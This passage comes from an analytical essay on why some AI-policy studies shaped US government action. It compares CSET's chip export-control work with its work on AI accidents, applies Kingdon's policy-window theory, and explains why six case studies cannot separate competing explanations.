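Chance might explain why the footnotes leave out superintelligence, though. If, hypothetically, superintelligence made up 5 percent of the study's citable points and the research service picked eight points at random, there would be about a 66 percent chance (0.95⁸) of it picking none on superintelligence. The footnotes are therefore only weak evidence of a preference for present-day language. Official readers also do not always avoid the subject, since the British government wrote openly about AGI in 2021.

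#### Chips and accidents at CSET

A comparison within CSET gives better evidence about the value of friends in office. The centre worked on both computer chips and AI accidents, with the same donor and the same connections in Washington. Its chip specialists had a visible effect. In ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*, Jordan Schneider describes how Saif Khan studied the chip industry at CSET, then joined the National Security Council and the Commerce Department, where he helped build the current system of export controls. Khan has served under both Biden and Trump. By contrast, CSET's 2021 brief on accidents is only weakly connected to any law.

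Money and connections cannot explain why work on chip controls had more influence than work on AI accidents, since both had them. A better explanation is that chip controls were more feasible. The Commerce Department already had the power to restrict exports, and only a few companies make the machines that print advanced chips, so officials could act quickly and expect results. Nobody had equivalent power over AI accidents. Chip controls were also expected to keep the United States ahead of China, a goal with support in both parties, while accident prevention was not aimed at a rival.

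It is odd that CSET's best-known success was a policy to preserve American technological superiority, since Open Philanthropy funded the centre partly because it agreed with Danzig that Washington cared too much about that superiority. Supporters of the controls can reply that a larger American lead leaves more time for safety, which is also the result of the 2013 Oxford model of an AI race. Danzig would object that a lead does not prevent the leader's own accidents.

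#### Ready when the moment came

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that a government usually makes a major change when three things coincide: people see a problem, someone has a workable proposal, and the political mood is favourable. These "policy windows" may close quickly, so specialists who start writing proposals after a crisis are often too late. Khan said that few people cared about AI policy during his years at CSET, so the staff had time to keep "policy ideas on the shelf for when the policy window opened".

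ChatGPT opened a policy window for advanced AI in November 2022, but it cannot explain earlier government actions. The United States imposed its chip export controls in October 2022, the same month the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Both had more to do with China, Russia and older nuclear policy than with changing views of AI.

Kingdon's theory also makes it hard to say what a successful study contributed. When a policy window opens, officials may take whichever proposal is available, and they might have found the same idea in another study if that one had not existed. Incident reporting is a likely example, since aviation had used it for decades.

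#### Too few cases

These causes are hard to separate in RAND's own history. In 2018 Geist and Lohn thought that superintelligence would make nuclear security irrelevant, and they took the subject no further. In September 2026 RAND published a paper on American strategy for superintelligence, which is the first item in *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, RAND's presentation of its work on AI. Three things had happened in the meantime. Matheny took over RAND in July 2022, and RAND's *The Future Could Be Brilliant* (2022) gives the prevention of "technological disaster" as one of his priorities. ChatGPT appeared four months later, and RAND received Open Philanthropy's $16 million in 2023. Any of these might have been enough to change RAND's direction, and they happened within about a year and a half of each other, so the change fits all three explanations equally well.

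Comparing the six studies (one each from the Belfer Center, RAND, Oxford and CSET, and two from CNAS) does not show which of the five explanations account for their influence. Each explanation either applies to a study or does not, which gives 32 possible combinations, and six studies can cover at most six of them. To isolate one cause, a researcher would need two studies that differed only in that cause, and no two of these do.

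An explanation can also easily fit by chance. Suppose that none of the explanations had anything to do with influence, and that each had a 50 percent chance of matching the outcome of any given study. Each explanation would then have about an 11 percent chance of fitting at least five of the six studies, and the chance that at least one of the five explanations would fit that well is 44 percent. This calculation assumes that the explanations are independent, which is not quite true, but it shows why a fairly good fit is weak evidence for an explanation.

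Internal records would be more useful than further comparisons. Documents the Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show who hired Buchanan and who paid him, which outsiders could otherwise only have guessed. Early drafts of the 2022 nuclear posture review or of California's reporting law might show which studies, if any, the drafters consulted.
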